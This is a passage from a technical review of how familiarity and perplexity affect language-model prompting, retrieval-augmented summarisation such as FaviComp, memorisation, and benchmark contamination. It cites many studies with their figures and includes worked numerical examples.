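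Chang and Jia found no correlation between an example's perplexity and its score on any task or model, except that the best examples did not have extremely high perplexity. They report that Nguyen and Wong also found little correlation in a concurrent study.

This result may differ from the one for instructions because the two studies varied different parts of the prompt, though both tested AG News with a version of OPT. Gonen and colleagues compared instructions while keeping the inputs the same, so perplexity captured how naturally each instruction described the task. Chang and Jia kept the format the same and compared the inputs of the examples. A news story used as an example may have high perplexity because it is about an obscure company, which has little to do with how well the story illustrates the task.

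Selecting examples by their measured effect also worked on somewhat different material. Examples chosen to help GPT-J classify short film reviews raised its average accuracy on IMDB's longer reviews from 86.5% to 90.5%. This method needs labelled test questions and many runs of the model, whereas selecting by perplexity needs neither.

Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, asked whether it matters that the model already knows the answers in the examples. They used questions with several correct answers, such as lists of films or people, and gave the models no supporting passages. They compared three sets of examples, for which the model had given none, about half, or all or nearly all of the correct answers when tested beforehand.

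The half-known examples gave the highest score for exact answers in all six combinations of three datasets and two models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5. The gains over random examples were small, between 0.3 and 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that a mixture encourages the model both to use its stored knowledge and to make educated guesses. On school maths problems, accuracy was 36.4% with a mixture of three problems that Llama 2 had solved and three that it had not. Examples it had solved gave 32.0%, slightly worse than the 33.1% from examples it had failed.

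Another experiment from the same paper supports familiarity more clearly. The researchers kept the example questions the same but showed only one correct answer to each, varying how predictable that answer was to Llama 2. For a question about American presidents, they could show a famous president or an obscure one. On all three datasets, scores tended to rise as the answers shown became more predictable. The model had no passages to read, so it had to answer from parametric knowledge, and familiar answers may have prompted it to recall other facts. It is less clear that they would help when the answer is in a passage and the model has nothing to recall.

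### Examples that identify the task

An example can be very familiar to a model and still give little information about the task. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs, Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, followed by the USA as the query. The pairs fit two rules, naming the capital and naming the largest city, so the answer could be either Washington or New York. If the pairs are Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul, only the largest-city rule fits. If a model predicts capitals, Sydney is the more surprising answer, which is why it is informative.

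In a test of this, two Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. Some prompts used ambiguous examples, which fitted several plausible rules, and others used identifying examples, such as distinctive national sports. The test questions were the same for both. The 30-billion-parameter model answered 16.4% of the questions correctly with eight ambiguous examples and 55.9% with eight identifying ones. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 20.2% and 60.2%. Adding more ambiguous examples did not help the larger model, which had scored 26.5% with only two.

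A second task, naming a person associated with a company, gave smaller differences in the same direction. With eight examples, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 84.5% for the larger model and from 82.0% to 99.0% for the smaller one. The two sets of examples contained different countries or companies, so they may have differed in more than clarity. The experiment shows that informative examples matter, but it did not measure perplexity, so it does not show that familiar examples are worse.

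Informative examples can also make up for an unfamiliar instruction. Suppose an instruction makes the wrong task 20 times as likely as the right one, but each example is three times as probable under the right task. After two examples, the wrong task is still ahead by 20 to 9. After three, the right task leads by 27 to 20, and after six it leads by 729 to 20. Tong and colleagues derive a bound on the error of an idealised model that has the same form:

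error ≲ β × exp(−αN + c)

Here N is the number of examples, α is the amount of evidence each one provides (unrelated to the weight α above), c is the fixed penalty for the unfamiliar instruction, and β is a constant. With enough examples, the evidence outweighs this penalty. Ambiguous examples have a small α, so the model needs many more of them.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), likewise argues that the influence of an instruction's wording generally shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The exception is a prompt whose examples carry different misleading instructions, because each new example then adds a new source of confusion.

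An experiment with the larger Qwen3 model fits this account. The researchers gave it between 1 and 50 addition problems in which a multiplication sign replaced the plus sign but the answers were still sums. Each additional example changed the probability of the correct digits a lot at first, then less as the examples accumulated. When the wrong sign varied from one example to the next, the changes stayed large even with many examples. Familiar wording may therefore matter most in prompts without examples, such as those that Gonen and colleagues tested.

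Examples also need to resemble the questions the model will face. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They rewrote some of the reviews to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. Although every example was still correct, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell as the share of rewritten ones grew, sometimes below the score with no examples. The effect appeared across several model families, including the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and was generally larger for smaller models.

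Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the repeated negation as part of the task and applied it to reviews where it did not belong. If so, an example's resemblance to the questions matters separately from its resemblance to the training data. A familiarity rule measures only the latter, so it could select unsuitable examples when the questions come from an unusual source.

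## Rewriting retrieved evidence in words the model finds likely

FaviComp (Jung et al., 2024) applies a familiarity rule to each token as a model writes a summary. Its premise is that a summary can contain the right facts and still fail to help, because the model that writes it and the model that reads it differ in the knowledge they encode and the wording they handle best.

### How FaviComp writes a summary

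Two models produce the summary together. The summariser receives the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction to summarise whatever helps answer the question. The target model receives the question and an instruction to write a helpful context, but not the passages, so it has to rely on its parametric knowledge. Both models also receive the summary written so far.

The program builds the summary one token at a time, always picking the token with the highest value of

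α × log P_target(token | question, summary so far) + (1 − α) × log P_summariser(token | question, passages, summary so far)

Once the summary is complete, the target model reads it together with the question and gives its answer.

The output ranges from a plain summary of the passages when α is 0 to text written purely from the target model's memory when α is 1, and Jung and colleagues set α to 0.5. The formula has the same form as the one Liu and colleagues used to paraphrase instructions, but the target model has a larger role here because it is given its own instruction to supply information. Its probabilities therefore reflect what it has learned about the subject as well as how it would phrase a sentence.

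The method needs no training, but the two models must share a vocabulary, and running both takes longer. Jung and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 4.0 for a plain summary.

### Results on five datasets

The tests used five datasets of 3,610 to 12,576 questions each. Questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly need one document, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue need facts from several. For each question, a retriever fetched five passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in per cent, with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the summariser.

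| Context | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 57.2 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Raw passages | 42.6 | 67.6 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 8.2 |
| Text from memory (α = 1) | 32.3 | 59.7 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| Plain summary (α = 0) | 39.4 | 64.2 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 7.7 |
| FaviComp (α = 0.5) | 42.8 | 68.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 10.8 |

FaviComp beat plain summaries by 2.9 to 3.9 points on every dataset. Its lead over raw passages varied much more, from 7.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 0.2 on Natural Questions, where 0.2 points is about seven questions.

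Jung and colleagues state that FaviComp outperformed every other method on every dataset, apart from an idealised condition that used only the relevant documents, but their figures include an exception. With the larger model Mixtral 8x7B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 46.3% with raw passages, 44.1% with a trained summariser called CompAct and 43.6% with FaviComp. F1 was higher with FaviComp than with raw passages, at 44.5 against 42.1. Accuracy can exceed F1 only if it counts answers as correct when they contain extra words, which F1 penalises. Mixtral therefore seems to have found the answer more often with raw passages, but stated it more concisely with FaviComp's summaries.

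FaviComp did less well in a later comparison. *REVA* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it against a method that deletes words from the passages instead of rewriting them, keeping the words that received the most attention from the target model in earlier queries. FaviComp scored 36.4 F1 and the deletion method 44.0. FaviComp's summaries averaged 235 tokens and the shortened passages 492, and Nguyen and colleagues do not treat the test as a matched comparison. The result still suggests that FaviComp's advantage depends on the set-up.

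The gains may also depend on how strong the target model is. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models the same 500 HotpotQA questions, first with the original paragraphs and then with the output of RECOMP, a compressor trained on that dataset. The weakest model gained 23.8 points from the compression and the strongest lost 0.2. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test FaviComp, which writes a different summary for each target model. In Jung and colleagues' results, however, Mixtral gained more over plain summaries than Llama did on four of the five datasets, partly because Mixtral's plain summaries were poor. They were worse than the raw passages on HotpotQA and worse than no context on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

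### Easier wording or remembered facts

FaviComp could raise accuracy by rewording the evidence so that the target model handles it more easily, or by adding facts from the model's memory. Only the rewording might also help with new material, because the model can't recall facts it hasn't learned.

Jung and colleagues divided the questions in the three multi-document datasets by whether the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. FaviComp was more accurate than plain summaries and CompAct when the answer was missing, but the three methods performed about equally well when it was present. This suggests that most of the gain came from the model's memory. If easier wording were the main cause, FaviComp should also have been more accurate when the passages contained an answer for the model to read.

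One of the paper's examples shows that the split is imperfect. A HotpotQA question asks whether *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* or *Skeptic* was published first. The retrieved passages date the *Chronicle* to 1988 but do not mention *Skeptic*. The plain summary compared the *Chronicle* with a third magazine, *Philanthropy*, and the target model answered "Philanthropy magazine". FaviComp wrote that *Skeptic* was first published in 1992, and the model then correctly chose the *Chronicle*.

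The year 1992 came from the target model's memory, but the passages name the correct magazine, so searching them for the answer would put this question in the group with sufficient evidence. Memory may therefore have helped in both groups. Scoring only the final answer can also miss errors in the summary. If FaviComp had wrongly written 2001 instead of 1992, the answer would still have counted as correct.

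Another example is meant to illustrate the benefit of familiar wording. The question asks for a Hungarian-British screenwriter's film of an Offenbach opera. Given a plain summary, the target model answered with the screenwriter's name, Emeric Pressburger, instead of the film's. FaviComp's summary had a slightly lower perplexity, 1.96 against 2.30, and led to the correct answer, *The Tales of Hoffmann*. But it also described Pressburger as "a Hungarian-British screenwriter", which the plain summary did not. That phrase links the passage to the question, so the improvement may not have come from more familiar wording.

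A better test of wording is to use the same model as summariser and target, so that both find the same wording likely. Jung and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, and FaviComp still beat plain summaries, by 1.0 point on Natural Questions, 2.1 on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, 3.1 on MuSiQue and 5.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A mismatch between two models cannot explain these gains. FaviComp might still help by smoothing out awkward phrases that a plain summary copies from the passages, but it is hard to see why that would help most on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model's memory is a more plausible explanation there, because text written from memory alone produced better answers than the raw passages, 24.8% against 22.0%.

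Adding remembered text to the prompt did not have the same effect. In the 2025 version of the paper, Jung and colleagues placed a plain summary and a text written from memory side by side in the prompt. On HotpotQA this gave an F1 score of 36.5, compared with 38.5 for the summary alone and 41.6 for FaviComp. The combined text scored below the summary on four of the five datasets. The way FaviComp merges the two sources therefore matters, perhaps because the result is short and consistent, whereas two separate texts can contradict each other and the target model then has to resolve the conflict.

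### Perplexity and accuracy as α increases

Varying α shows whether lower perplexity keeps improving the answers. Jung and colleagues found that as α rose from 0 to 0.5, the summaries' perplexity fell and accuracy improved. Above 0.5, accuracy fell even though perplexity kept falling at first. At 0.9 and 1, perplexity rose slightly, which they attribute to the target model's uncertainty when it has little evidence.

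A developer who set α to minimise perplexity would therefore have chosen too high a value, which can reduce accuracy considerably. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 33.0% at α = 0.5 to 22.7% at α = 1, below the 30.1% for a plain summary.

When the passages did not contain the answer, accuracy was highest at an α of 0.5 or 0.7. When they did, accuracy stayed about the same up to 0.5 and then dropped considerably. For these questions, the summaries became more predictable as α rose to 0.5 but accuracy did not improve, which is further evidence that easier wording was not the main cause.

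### A new name against an old one

In the *Skeptic* example, memory filled a gap in the evidence. The outcome can differ when memory contradicts the evidence, as with the invented Tidal Survey Agency. Suppose the retriever returns the bulletin about the new head, Maren Okulis, and an older page that names her predecessor, Piet Lanning. The summary so far reads "The head of the Tidal Survey Agency is", and each surname counts as one token.

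| | Okulis (new) | Lanning (old) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the summariser | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability from the target model | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| Combined score at α = 0.5 | −3.71 | −1.68 |

The summariser is given the bulletin and rates the new name 12 times as likely as the old one. The target model is not given the bulletin at this stage and rates the old name 700 times as likely as the new one. With equal weights, the combined odds favour the old name, so FaviComp writes "Lanning". The summary then repeats what the target model learned in training, and the target model gives the wrong answer even though the retriever found the right one.

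The two names have equal scores when

(1 − α) × log(0.6 / 0.05) = α × log(0.7 / 0.001)

With natural logarithms, this gives α = 2.48 / (2.48 + 6.55), or about 0.28. The old name scores higher at any α above that. A developer could keep the new name by choosing a lower α, but would lose some of the benefit of memory on questions like the one about *Skeptic*.

The new name has a better chance if the old page is not among the passages. The summariser might then give "Okulis" a probability of 0.95 and "Lanning" 0.0005, a ratio of 1,900 to 1, which is enough for "Okulis" to outscore "Lanning" at an α of 0.5. A third token could still win. If the summariser gives "appointed" a probability of 0.02 and the target model gives it 0.1, its combined score is −3.11, compared with −3.48 for "Okulis". The sentence could then continue "appointed by the minister", which is true but leaves out the answer.

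Jung and colleagues argue that FaviComp uses parametric knowledge "only when necessary", possibly when the summariser is uncertain, because it picks the target model's preferred token only if that token's probability is higher than that of the summariser's preferred token. The example meets this condition (0.7 is higher than 0.6), but memory was unnecessary because the passages contained the current name and the summariser clearly preferred it.

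The formula does not enforce the condition either. The old name, "Lanning", wins whenever the target model gives it a probability above 0.012. At 0.1, for example, it would still win, even though the summariser would give the new name a far higher probability. The outcome depends on how low a probability the target model gives the new name, which can be low because the name is wrong or just because it never appeared in this role in the model's training data.

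In Jung and colleagues' tests, accuracy stayed steady up to 0.5 on questions whose answers were in the passages, which suggests that such conflicts did little damage. But the passages came from 2018, and Llama 3 dates from 2024. The model's memory was generally more recent than the evidence, so the tests would rarely have included a new fact that contradicted an old memory.

*When Less is More* (2026) found evidence of the same kind of error in another form of compression, in which a compressor turns a passage into a short series of numerical vectors and a second model reconstructs the text from them. Known facts in the test passages were changed, for instance to say that Einstein was born in France. At 16-fold compression, answers to questions about the changed facts followed the passage 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor, but only 65% with a 90-billion-parameter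 one. A standard measure of word overlap with the original text did not reveal the problem, because the larger model scored higher on it (0.86 against 0.81).

The results show that compression can replace what a passage states with what a model already knows, which the paper calls knowledge overwriting. The change can be hard to notice when the compressed text is fluent and appears faithful. The results don't show how often FaviComp would reject a true new fact, because these compressors do not use a familiarity rule and the facts changed in the passages were false.

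### Choosing among summaries by perplexity

It might be safer to have the summariser write several summaries on its own and then choose the most predictable one. The target model's memory would then not influence the wording. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that perplexity was a poor guide for choosing between summaries.

In one experiment, researchers generated ten summaries for each question, ranked them by their perplexity to Llama 3.1 8B and grouped them by rank. They then correlated each group's rank with the accuracy of the answers it produced. On HotpotQA, the correlation was 0.02 for exact matches with the correct answer and −0.07 for F1. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same summaries gave −0.32 for exact matches and +0.30 for F1. With only ten groups, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the perplexity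 correlations on the five datasets was that strong.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to perplexity's sensitivity to length and style. A version of perplexity designed for long texts that gives more weight to key tokens did no better on HotpotQA.

Perplexity may be more informative for comparing questions. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) combines it with measures of relevance and readability to predict how well Llama 3 8B would answer Natural Questions. Using several types of measure together gave the best predictions. In one example, a passage about the player with the most MVP awards in the NBA omits his name, and the model answered correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it. Tian and colleagues suggest that the missing name makes the passage harder to predict. If so, high perplexity would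 be a useful warning. But low perplexity can also indicate a well-known subject on which the model would have answered correctly anyway, which doesn't help in choosing between two summaries for the same question.

### The Spectrum Projection Score

Hu and colleagues' alternative, the Spectrum Projection Score, compares a summary with the target model's internal representations. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The score is calculated in three steps:

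1. The program analyses a large matrix of the model's own vectors, such as those for its vocabulary, and finds the main directions in which they vary. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the variation.
2. The target model reads the summary, and the program takes the vectors from its second-to-last layer. For each position in the vectors, it keeps the largest value found in any token. The resulting vector, x, is meant to preserve distinctive words that an average would dilute.
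3. The program measures how much of x lies outside the main directions:

score = ‖(I − P)x‖

Here P projects a vector onto the main directions, I leaves it unchanged, and the double bars mean length. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers and the main directions covered the first two. A summary with x = (3, 4, 1) would score 1, and one with x = (3, 4, 5) would score 5. The rule selects the summary with the lower score, on the view that the target model can make better use of a summary that lies closer to its main directions.

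In the same ranking test, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with exact matches on HotpotQA, far stronger than perplexity's. But grouping makes the relationship look closer than it is for individual summaries. When Hu and colleagues compared a summary that led to a correct answer with one that led to a wrong answer, the score identified the better one about 55% of the time on HotpotQA and 50% on MuSiQue, compared with 50% for guessing.

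In the main experiment, CompAct wrote five summaries per question, and the target model received the one with the best score. A filter skipped the extra summaries when they seemed unlikely to help. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged here over the five datasets.

| Target model | One summary | Lowest perplexity | Lowest projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
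| Qwen3 8B | 27.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8 | 25.7 | 29.1 |

For Llama and Gemma, generating extra summaries and choosing the most predictable one was no better than using a single summary. Choosing by projection score instead gained about three points with each model.

Choosing summaries by perplexity did better than choosing them by projection score in two cases, both with Qwen3. On HotpotQA, perplexity gave 29.6% exact matches against 28.8%, although the projection score had the higher F1. On Natural Questions, perplexity gave 30.0% exact matches against 28.0%, and an F1 of 45.9 against 38.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 had probably been trained on much of both datasets, so choosing by perplexity favoured summaries that matched memorised content, which raised the score but reduced generalisability.

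The paper's evidence is that Qwen3 answered much more confidently than Llama. The average entropy of its answers, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.46 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on Natural Questions, compared with 1.49 and 1.16 for Llama. But a model can be confident without having memorised anything, and Qwen3 gave fewer correct answers than Llama on both datasets. The paper reports no entropy for the other three datasets, where perplexity had no such advantage, so it is unclear whether these two were unusual. All the exact-match scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests samples of 500 questions. If so, the differences amount to four questions on HotpotQA and ten on Natural Questions. The experiment also included no new material, so the loss of generalisability is a hypothesis.

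### Whether internal alignment avoids the problem

The projection score may have a similar bias against new information. Hu and colleagues' rule rejects summaries with high scores, and a nearly identical calculation is a standard way to detect inputs that differ from a model's training data. *ViM* (2022), developed for image classifiers, finds the main directions of the training data and measures how much of a new input lies outside them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) says this quantity rises as an input departs from the training data.

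The comparison is not exact, because the projection score can use the vectors for the model's vocabulary instead of its training examples. A new surname usually consists of word pieces already in the vocabulary, so it might not lie far outside the main directions even if those pieces never appeared together in the model's training data. The score could therefore treat "Maren Okulis" much like any other name, whereas perplexity would penalise it heavily. The published results cover only established datasets, so nobody can tell from them whether this happens.

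Length might also affect the score. Adding a token can raise the largest value at a position but never lower it, so longer summaries tend to have larger vectors, possibly with more of each vector outside the main directions. Selecting low scores could then favour shorter summaries, which have less room for new details.

Unlike FaviComp, the projection score only selects from finished summaries, so it could pass over a summary that names Okulis but could not replace her name with Lanning's.

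## How known and memorised content raises benchmark scores

Hu and colleagues suggested that Qwen3 did well with predictable summaries on two datasets because those summaries matched memorised content. But a model may also find a text predictable for other reasons, and perplexity alone cannot show which applies.

### Four causes of low perplexity

Common wording makes a text predictable even when its content is new. A model can predict most of "The meeting will start at ten and should last about an hour" without knowing anything about the meeting.

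A model that has learned a fact can predict words that depend on it, even in sentences that do not occur in its training data. For example, once a model has learned where the Eiffel Tower is, it can easily predict the last word of "My aunt wanted to see the Eiffel Tower, so she booked a hotel in Paris".

A model can predict a memorised passage because it has learned the exact sequence of words. Typical examples are software licences and Bible verses, which many websites reproduce.

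Text generated by one model tends to be predictable to a similar model, because models mostly generate tokens to which they assign high probability, and models with similar training assign similar probabilities. For example, if one version of Llama summarises a company's unpublished accounts, the summary may be more predictable to another version than the accounts are, even though neither version was trained on the figures.

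Only known facts and memorised passages suggest that the model could answer a question without the text. A passage in common wording, or one written by a similar model, can be just as predictable but contain an answer the model has never seen.

A memorised passage can be full of rare words. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" begins "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves", and some of these words occur almost nowhere else. A model that has memorised the poem still gives "toves" a high probability after "slithy". A rule based on perplexity would therefore class the poem as familiar, although a rule based on word frequency would class it as unfamiliar.

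The opening of a memorised passage may still be hard to predict, because too few tokens have appeared to identify the text. Suppose a model has memorised a 32-token passage from a poem, and gives each of the first 8 tokens a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 24 a probability of 0.98. The opening has a perplexity of 100, the rest about 1.02, and the whole passage about 3.2. If the program scores the passage after a question that names the poem, the opening should become easier to predict.

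*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied memorisation in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. It counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Passages with unpredictable openings were more likely to be memorised, except those that followed a simple repeating or counting pattern. The paper suggests this is because an unusual opening often has only one continuation in the training data. Among passages with fewer than six copies in the training data, rare words made memorisation less likely. "Jabberwocky" is easy to memorise because people have copied it so often, but an obscure poem with as many invented words would probably stay unpredictable.

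### How far predictability indicates copying

Models are more likely to have memorised passages with low perplexity. Prashanth and colleagues found that, among passages with few copies in the training data, the memorised ones had clearly lower perplexity than the rest, but perplexity was no longer a good guide to memorisation among heavily copied passages.

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, measured how often a model's highly predictable output appears verbatim in its training data. They had a Pythia model continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. They then searched the training data for every run of six output tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Of 4,701 such runs, 1,909 (41%) had an exact match. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear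 physics to 67% for drugs, perhaps because long drug names recur in the many medical papers in the training data.

Most of this highly predictable text was therefore not a word-for-word copy, although the search may have missed some matches because it split text into tokens differently from the model. A six-token match is also weak evidence of memorisation, because many people could independently write a phrase like "a function that takes as input an", which was one of the matched runs. About a fifth of the runs occurred between 1 and 49 times in the training data, and these are more likely to have been copied from a particular source.

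Some runs were predictable only because of the text before them. About 21% repeated part of the prompt. Others, such as "a sudden influx of fast neutrons", had a perplexity above 4,000 when scored on their own.

A more direct test of copying is to delete a passage from the training data and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. After they deleted every exact copy and retrained the model from scratch, it still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-copies that the deletion had missed, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages,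 the figure fell to about 1%. A correct prediction therefore does not prove that a model was trained on that exact text, though the training data usually contained something close.

All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones memorise more. In the Pythia models, text that was neither heavily duplicated nor a simple pattern made up 4.5% of what the smallest model memorised and 11.3% of what the largest did. Low perplexity may therefore indicate memorisation of unusual text more often in current models than in these.

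### Known facts and contamination

A model may be able to answer a benchmark question from memory because it learned the fact from general text in its training data, or because that data included the question itself. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close equivalents, in the training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where benchmarks are published.

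A model that knows the relevant fact or has memorised the benchmark answer can answer correctly whatever context it receives. Knowing the capitals of Europe helps with any question about them, but remembering the answer to one benchmark item helps only on that benchmark.

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) estimate how much contamination raises a score. They mark the questions that overlap with the training data, then subtract the model's accuracy on the unmarked questions from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. If a model answers 70% of all questions correctly but only 64% of the unmarked ones, the estimated gain is 6 points. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, they concluded that developers' own reports had often underestimated the effect. Larger models generally gained more from contamination than smaller ones, as long as their scores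 still had room to rise. The estimate cannot prove that contamination caused the difference, because questions about well-known subjects may be easier and also more likely to overlap with the training data.

### How a score rises without better use of context

A familiarity rule can benefit from what a model already knows if the model can answer many of the questions from memory and the selected context does not disturb those answers. The metric must also credit an answer whatever its source, as exact match and F1 do, because they compare only the model's answer with the correct one. The score is then

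accuracy = k × r + (1 − k) × u

Here k is the no-context accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly without context. r is the share of those questions that it still answers correctly with the context. u is the share of the questions it gets wrong without context that it answers correctly with the context.

One rule might select familiar passages, which rarely contradict what the model learned in training, while another might select passages that are more likely to contain the answer but are sometimes confusing.

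| | Familiar passages | Informative passages |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers kept (r) | 98% | 90% |
| Other questions answered (u) | 25% | 35% |
| Accuracy if k is 75% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy if k is 50% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy if k is 0 | 25.0% | 35.0% |

The familiar passages give the higher score when the model's accuracy without context is above about 56%, even though they are worse at supplying answers the model lacks.

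Retrieval seems to help least with topics that models already know well. In *RARE* (2026), retrieval raised accuracy by 7.1 points on questions based on general Wikipedia articles, compared with 33.4 points in the subject area where it helped most.

Retrieved text can also make a model answer incorrectly when it would have been right from memory. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models that searched repeatedly for evidence on scientific questions got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without context. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without context, avoiding this loss would add about 4 points, slightly more than FaviComp's advantage over plain summaries with Llama 3 8B. Selecting text by familiarity might avoid part of the loss by favouring text that agrees with the model's memory, but the study did not test this.

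Familiar context might also prompt a model to recall something it would otherwise miss. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Thinking to Recall*. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about factual questions, listed the facts it mentioned, and removed any that gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and supplied the list as context. Over repeated attempts, the model was more likely to reach the correct answer with these facts than with meaningless filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered incorrectly without context but correctly when given facts about the other kings.

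The comparison with filler matters because extra text can help even if it has no content. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, the model answered 20.6% correctly with reasoning turned off and 26.2% correctly when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times.

On the same questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the model recalled in its reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arose because harder questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. The model produced the facts itself, so they were presumably familiar to it. The experiment shows that related facts can prompt recall, but not that familiar facts do so better, because it did not compare them with equally relevant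 but unfamiliar ones.

Prior knowledge can also raise the scores of search methods. In query expansion, a language model writes a passage that might answer the query, and the search program uses it to look for real passages. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on three fact-checking datasets. On FEVER, whose claims require evidence from Wikipedia, one method with GPT-4o-mini raised the share of evidence in the top five results from 26.8% to 37.3%.

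For 83.5% of the claims, GPT-4o-mini's passage included a statement that followed from the dataset's own evidence. The search found 40.0% of the evidence for these claims and 23.4% for the others. Without expansion, it found 26.8%, but that baseline covers all claims, and the claims without such a statement may have been harder. Including such a statement shows only that the model could state the fact, not that it had seen the benchmark. Still, the results suggest that a method can appear to improve search in general when it mainly helps on subjects the model already knows.

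### Replacing the names in a benchmark

If memory raises scores, replacing the names in a benchmark should lower them. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SeedRG, a program that replaces names automatically. It works out the chain of facts behind each question, then swaps the names in the question and its documents for little-known or invented ones of the same type. For example, the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes Mellow Vibes Harmony. The program checks that the chain of facts is unchanged, and rejects the new question if a model answers it correctly without context in any of three attempts.

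The paper uses two measures to judge whether a benchmark tests retrieval:

leakage error = accuracy without context

answerability accuracy = accuracy with the correct documents − accuracy without context

A good benchmark has low leakage error and high answerability accuracy. Leakage here includes facts a model learned from general training text, so a high leakage error does not prove contamination.

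The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA, on a second multi-document dataset that the paper calls WikiHop, and on QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of four retrieval systems.

| Benchmark | No context | Correct documents | Gap between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original | 50.0% | 83.8% | 2.7 |
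| HotpotQA, names replaced | 1.4% | 43.2% | 17.6 |
| WikiHop, original | 62.9% | 82.9% | 18.6 |
| WikiHop, names replaced | 11.4% | 57.1% | 10.0 |
| QASC, original | 75.0% | 93.0% | 3.0 |
| QASC, names replaced | 14.0% | 85.0% | 7.0 |

GPT-5 answered at least half of the questions in each original benchmark without any documents. After the replacement, its score on QASC was close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. Part of the drop occurred because SeedRG discards questions that a model can answer without context. The paper reports that leakage fell by at least 78%, but its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show smaller reductions of 71% on HotpotQA (from 45.9% to 13.5%) and 67% on WikiHop (from 38.6% to 12.9%).

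The gap between the retrieval systems widened on HotpotQA, where they had scored almost the same before, but shrank on WikiHop. The samples are small (74 questions for HotpotQA, 70 for WikiHop and 100 for QASC), so the 17.6-point gap on HotpotQA amounts to 13 questions.

GPT-5's accuracy with the correct documents also roughly halved on HotpotQA. Memory may have been helping the model even when it had the evidence. Or the replacement may have made some questions harder or introduced inconsistencies, in which case the lower scores are not due only to the loss of known facts.

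*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that unfamiliar names are not the main problem. It compares two versions of the same documents and 1,200 questions, one with real names and one with invented names. Without documents, models scored an F1 of about 20 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one. Given ten documents that included all the necessary ones, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. The paper suggests that memories of the real people and places can distract a model from the text.

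Models still scored higher on the real version when the system had to find the documents itself. With a single search, the gap between the two versions was 4.0 points wider than without documents for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points wider for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search found fewer of the necessary documents in the invented version, even though it used a language model to index both. When the system alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was narrower than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Familiar names can therefore raise a score by making evidence easier to find as well as by letting the model answer from memory.

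Neither SeedRG nor SynthWorlds tested a rule that selects context by familiarity. But GPT-5 can answer half of HotpotQA's questions without documents, and four different retrieval systems score within 3 points of each other, so a rule that discarded useful passages might score about as well as those systems.

### Equivalents of test questions in training data

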